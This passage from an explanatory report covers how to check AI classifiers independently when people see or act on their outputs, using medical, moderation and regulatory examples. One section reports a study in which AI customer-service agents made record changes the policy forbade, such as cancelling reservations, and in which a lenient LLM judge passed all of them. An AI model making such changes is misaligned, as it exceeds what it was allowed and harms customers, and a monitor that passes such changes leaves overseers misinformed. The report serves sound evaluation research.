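Hiding the score from the clinic's doctors would stop them from copying it, but it would do nothing about patients whose treatment the score has already changed. Other checks also have gaps, and the table shows which of the three routes each check closes.

| Check | Labellers see the output | Acting on the output changes what happens | The definition names the output |
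|---|---|---|---|
| People label first and see the output afterwards | Stops copying, but not habits learned earlier | No | No |
| A random share of cases gets unassisted labels | Stops copying, but not habits learned earlier | No | No |
| Frozen labels from before the classifier | Yes | Yes, for those old cases | Preserves the old definition |
| A panel that has never used the classifier | Yes | No | Only if the panel uses another definition |
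| Outcome anchor | Yes | No | Can show that the new category predicts nothing useful |
| Randomised deployment | Only with unassisted labels or outcomes | Yes | No |

An institution that defines a category by a classifier's score can check the classifier independently only if it also keeps a definition that people can apply without the software.

### Labelling without the output

The simplest change is to have doctors record a diagnosis from the scan before they see the AI's score, and then let them revise it. The clinic tests the AI against the first diagnosis and treats the patient according to the final one. Doctors still get the AI's help, though each case takes a little longer. The main weakness is that a doctor who knows the score is coming may not try very hard the first time. Past exposure to the AI can also influence the first diagnosis, since the first answers of Glickman and Sharot's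 participants drifted towards the AI's.

The clinic could instead have doctors label a random sample of cases without the reader's help. If the reader and the doctors agree on about 80% of cases, 250 of these labels would measure that agreement to within about five percentage points. The clinic has to choose the cases at random, because if doctors chose them, they would probably read the easy ones alone and ask for help with the rest.

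A small sample is less useful for a rare disease. If one scan in 100 shows disease, 250 random scans will include only two or three sick patients, too few to estimate how many cases the reader misses. The clinic can include more of the scans the reader flagged if it records each scan's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. But if it picks only one in 50 of the unflagged scans, each one counts as 50, and a single missed case will change the estimate a lot.

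### A blinded check of AI agents

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a blinded check in detail. The study covers 2,160 simulated conversations in which an AI agent serves an airline's or a shop's customers and can change their records. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged whether each conversation had gone well. Two people then independently labelled 120 of the conversations.

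They saw the company's policy, the customer's situation, the whole conversation and any changes to the records. They did not see which model had acted as the agent, which safeguards were on, the benchmark's answer key or any automated verdict. For each episode, they answered three yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Agreement between the two people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84% | 0.69 |
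| Did it comply with the policy? | 65%, then 74% after they clarified the criterion | 0.31 after clarification |
| Was it right to change the records, or to leave them alone? | 75% | 0.48 |

The two people met to settle the 80 of the 360 answers on which they still disagreed. They wrote down their reasons and kept the original labels, so Im could repeat the analysis using only the answers on which both had independently agreed. The main conclusions held, but the evaluators' ranking on policy compliance changed.

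The blinded labels showed that the AI judge was far too lenient, although it had looked dependable because it gave the same verdict 98% of the time when it judged an episode twice. In an estimated 40% of all episodes, it passed an agent that had mishandled the request, and it made the opposite mistake in only 2%. The annotators also confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent made a change it should have refused, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy didn't allow customers to cancel. The judge passed all 11, while a simple rule caught them by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had happened.

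A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11. When it also had the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered entirely correct. Without independent labels, a developer could easily have mistaken this strictness for accuracy.

One of the two annotators was Im, who designed the study, and the other was a colleague at the same company. Hiding the judge's verdicts kept the annotators from copying them, but it couldn't remove Im's expectations about where the judge would fail. Blinding also didn't make policy compliance easier to judge. The two annotators agreed so little on that question that their labels are a weak standard, and none of the evaluators in the main comparison did better than a rule that always answered "compliant".

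### Frozen labels and outside panels

A frozen set of labels is more useful if its owner also keeps each person's original answer, the date, the version of the instructions and a note of what software the person had seen. The clinic can then mix old scans into the doctors' current work without telling them. If the doctors once found disease in 20 of 100 old scans and now find it in 24, their standard has changed. If the share of new patients with a diagnosis has risen from 20% to 26% over the same period, that change probably explains about four of the six percentage points.

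The set becomes less useful if the scans leak into the classifier's training data, or if developers test against it so often that they tune the classifier to it. It also becomes outdated as patients and equipment change. The clinic can add a new batch every year and have the people who label it relabel some of the old scans, to check whether the two batches follow the same standard. They need to label the new batches without the classifier's help, or its mistakes will gradually enter the set.

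A panel from outside the clinic can supply those labels. Panel members who have never used the reader can't have picked up its scoring patterns, whereas the clinic's own doctors may have, even if its score is hidden from them. But specialists are expensive, and outsiders may follow different conventions, so the reader isn't necessarily wrong when its score differs from theirs. If the developer chooses the panel, as PathAI did for AIM-NASH, the panel members may share the conventions that the classifier learned.

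### Outcome anchors and randomised deployment

Evaluators can check a classifier against later outcomes instead of relying on labellers. This can take years, though, and some constructs, such as toxicity, have no suitable outcome. Where there is one, people who act on the classifier's output may change the outcome.

Evaluators can keep an independent check by running the classifier without showing anyone its output. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes twelve models that ran this way at Stanford Health Care, triggered by doctors' ordinary clicks in the records system. The hospital could discover, before any doctor relied on the models, that their accuracy differed from estimates based on past records. A silent trial prevents people from copying the output or changing treatment because of it, but only until the hospital starts showing the output.

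After that, the hospital has to withhold some of the tool's outputs at random or introduce the tool in randomly chosen places first. Comparing the two groups shows how the tool affects patients. The comparison may underestimate the effect if doctors who learn from the tool also treat patients in the other group differently, so randomising whole hospitals is sometimes better than randomising patients.

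### Correcting for results nobody collected

Randomly withholding the classifier's advice can also correct an accuracy estimate when that advice causes labels to go missing. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) studied models that predict whether a laboratory test will give an abnormal result. When a model predicts the result with near certainty, an alert advises the doctor not to order the test. Doctors who follow this advice leave the model's easiest predictions unchecked, which makes the model seem to be getting worse.

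Corbin and colleagues propose withholding each alert with a known probability, p. The evaluators ignore results that come in despite an alert, because doctors may override alerts for reasons that the records don't show. They count each test whose alert was withheld as 1/p tests.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 orders with p set at 10%, the model's predictions are right for 95% of the orders that would trigger an alert and 65% of the others.

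| | Orders | Results available | Model was right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would trigger an alert | 600 | 60 | 57 | 10 |
| Would not | 400 | 400 | 260 | 1 |

Without weights, the model was right in 317 of 460 cases, or 69%. With weights, its estimated accuracy is (57 × 10 + 260) / 1,000, or 83%, which matches its true accuracy. A lender can use the same calculation if it approves a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject.

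Corbin and colleagues simulated this procedure with models for three common tests at Stanford. The uncorrected AUC was up to 20% too low, an error that could lead a hospital to scrap a useful model. The weighted estimate matched the true AUC on average, but it became less precise as the hospital withheld fewer alerts. If p were 1% in the example, only about six results would represent all 600 alerts, and one extra mistake would lower the estimated accuracy by ten points.

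### Correcting for changed treatment

When doctors act on a prediction, evaluators can still observe the patient's outcome, but the prediction has influenced the treatment. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts a patient's risk of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. The doctor can discharge the patient with or without an early follow-up appointment, and the model predicts the risk for each option.

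Doctors give follow-up to the patients who worry them most, so the patients who don't get it are an unusually safe group. Looking only at this group would bias a hospital's test of the forecasts for patients without follow-up. Feng and colleagues correct for this by weighting each patient by 1/p, where p is now the probability that a similar patient would get the treatment this one got.

In the following example, the model has flagged 200 patients as likely to return if they get no follow-up.

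| Flagged patients | Number | Chance of no follow-up | Actually got none | Of those, readmitted | Weight | Weighted readmissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 100 | 10% | 10 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| High risk | 100 | 50% | 50 | 30 | 2 | 60 |

The uncorrected precision is 38 out of 60, or 63%. The corrected figure is 140 out of 200, or 70%, which is the share that would have returned if no one had received follow-up.

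If the hospital assigns follow-up at random, it knows p. The odds can be unequal, and in Feng and colleagues' simulations they favoured the treatment the model recommended. If doctors decide freely, the hospital has to estimate p from its records. This requires assuming that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment, and that the records contain everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the outcome. The first assumption is more likely to fail if the model is accurate, because doctors may then follow it almost every time. The hospital can't verify the second from its data.

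Feng and colleagues then use the estimate in a monitor that adds up how far the model's performance falls below a chosen minimum and alerts staff when the total crosses a limit. In their simulations, a monitor that ignored the changes in treatment was the fastest to react when the model got worse for all patients, partly because its figures had already dropped when doctors started using the model. But it was among the slowest in other scenarios.

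The best corrected monitor checked whether the forecasts were too extreme for any group of patients. It needs no weights, so it works even if some patients always get the same treatment, and it did about as well with ordinary records as with randomised ones. However, it depends on the records containing everything relevant, and all these results come from simulations.

Weighting cannot correct an outcome that the prediction helps to define. Feng and colleagues note that hospitals may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom the model had rated high-risk. In that case, readmission partly reflects a doctor's opinion of the score, even though the records show it as an event.

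### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

Independent labels are expensive, so evaluators want to get as much as possible from each one. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human sample to correct a large set of AI labels:

estimate = average AI label on the large set + average of (human label − AI label) on the small sample

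A forum could use this method to estimate what share of its comments are toxic. Suppose a classifier flags 12% of 10,000 comments. People then label another 500, chosen at random, without seeing the classifier's output. The classifier flags 66 of these and the people flag 51, so the classifier overestimates the toxic share by three percentage points. Subtracting this from 12% gives a corrected estimate of 9%.

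The human sample alone would have given 10.2%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. If the people and the classifier disagree on 25 of the 500 comments, the combined method's margin is about 2.0 points, roughly what 800 human labels alone would give. A poor classifier would add little. This one narrows the margin because it is usually right, so the difference between its label and the human label varies less from comment to comment than the human label does.

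The method treats the human label as correct, so it fails if the humans have seen the AI's answer. If the 500 comments appear with the classifier's labels, people might accept those labels on 20 of the 25 comments they would otherwise have disputed.

| | People label alone | People see the classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| Only the classifier says toxic | 20 | 4 |
| Only the people say toxic | 5 | 1 |
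| Correction | −3.0 points | −0.6 points |
| Estimate | 9.0% | 11.4% |
| Margin of error | ±2.0 points | ±1.1 points |

The estimate has moved most of the way back to the classifier's figure, and the margin of error has shrunk. The forum would now be confident that the true figure is between 10.3% and 12.5%, a range that excludes the 9% it found with independent labels. If people always accepted the classifier's label, the correction would be zero no matter how many comments they reviewed.

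### The cost of going without the tool

Withholding a useful tool can harm people. The tool in Pauling and colleagues' fracture study raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. If a hospital withheld an equally good tool from 500 children's examinations a year, it could expect about 36 extra wrong readings annually.

Much of this harm is avoidable. An evaluator who only needs independent labels can get them from a second reader who doesn't see the tool's output, while the child's own doctor still uses it. The hospital needs to withhold the tool from care only if it wants to learn how acting on the output affects patients.

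That kind of experiment is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether the tool helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example shows that an accurate model can lead to more deaths, so patients who go without the tool may do better. If hospitals can't all start using it on the same day, they can randomise the order in which they start, as in the Scottish troponin trial.

Once the benefit is clear, the case for withholding an alert depends on what the patient would lose. A patient could die without a sepsis warning, whereas withholding one of Corbin and colleagues' alerts means the patient has a blood test that the doctor was ordering anyway. A hospital could reasonably exempt its most urgent warnings from randomisation, but it would then have no randomised evidence about them.

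Independent checks also require people who can do the work unaided, but eventually every new radiologist may have trained with AI. A hospital could have trainees read some scans without AI and schedule regular unaided sessions for everyone else. This takes up expert time, and trainees might learn more slowly if the tool would have helped them learn. Recording a department's unaided readings before it adopts the tool takes much less effort, and no later study can fully replace that baseline.

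### What the rules require

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must deal with any loops that remain. This duty wouldn't cover a locked system such as AIM-NASH, which doesn't continue to learn, even if the people who check it gradually adopted its standard. Developers must also declare a system's accuracy, but Article 15 doesn't specify who should produce the labels used to measure it.

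Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to "remain aware" of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that regulators can easily enforce the requirement, partly because proving that people deferred too much requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Unassisted labels wouldn't establish the right decision, but they would show how people decide without the system. Making people aware of the bias may not help much either, since Vicente and Matute's warnings had little effect while the AI's advice was on screen.

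Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an independent check in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. But the rule doesn't require either person to make a judgement before seeing the system's answer.

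Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as those in education and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission may limit these duties for some products if other EU laws give equivalent protection.

The technical standards that will explain how to comply are mostly unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one, on quality management, as published. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias. A standard could also call for a random sample of unassisted labels, which regulators could inspect.

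In the United States, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers of AI-enabled medical devices plan how to monitor them after release. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comment on how to measure how well such devices perform in use. Neither document legally requires anyone to collect unassisted labels. Several of Feng's co-authors work at the FDA's device centre, but their paper doesn't represent the agency's policy.

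Medical journals use STARD as the standard checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy. One item on it is whether the people who set the reference standard knew the results of the test under study. STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends the checklist to AI. The checklist lets readers find out whether the reference standard was independent, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because a study can satisfy this item by reporting that its experts saw the AI's output before labelling.
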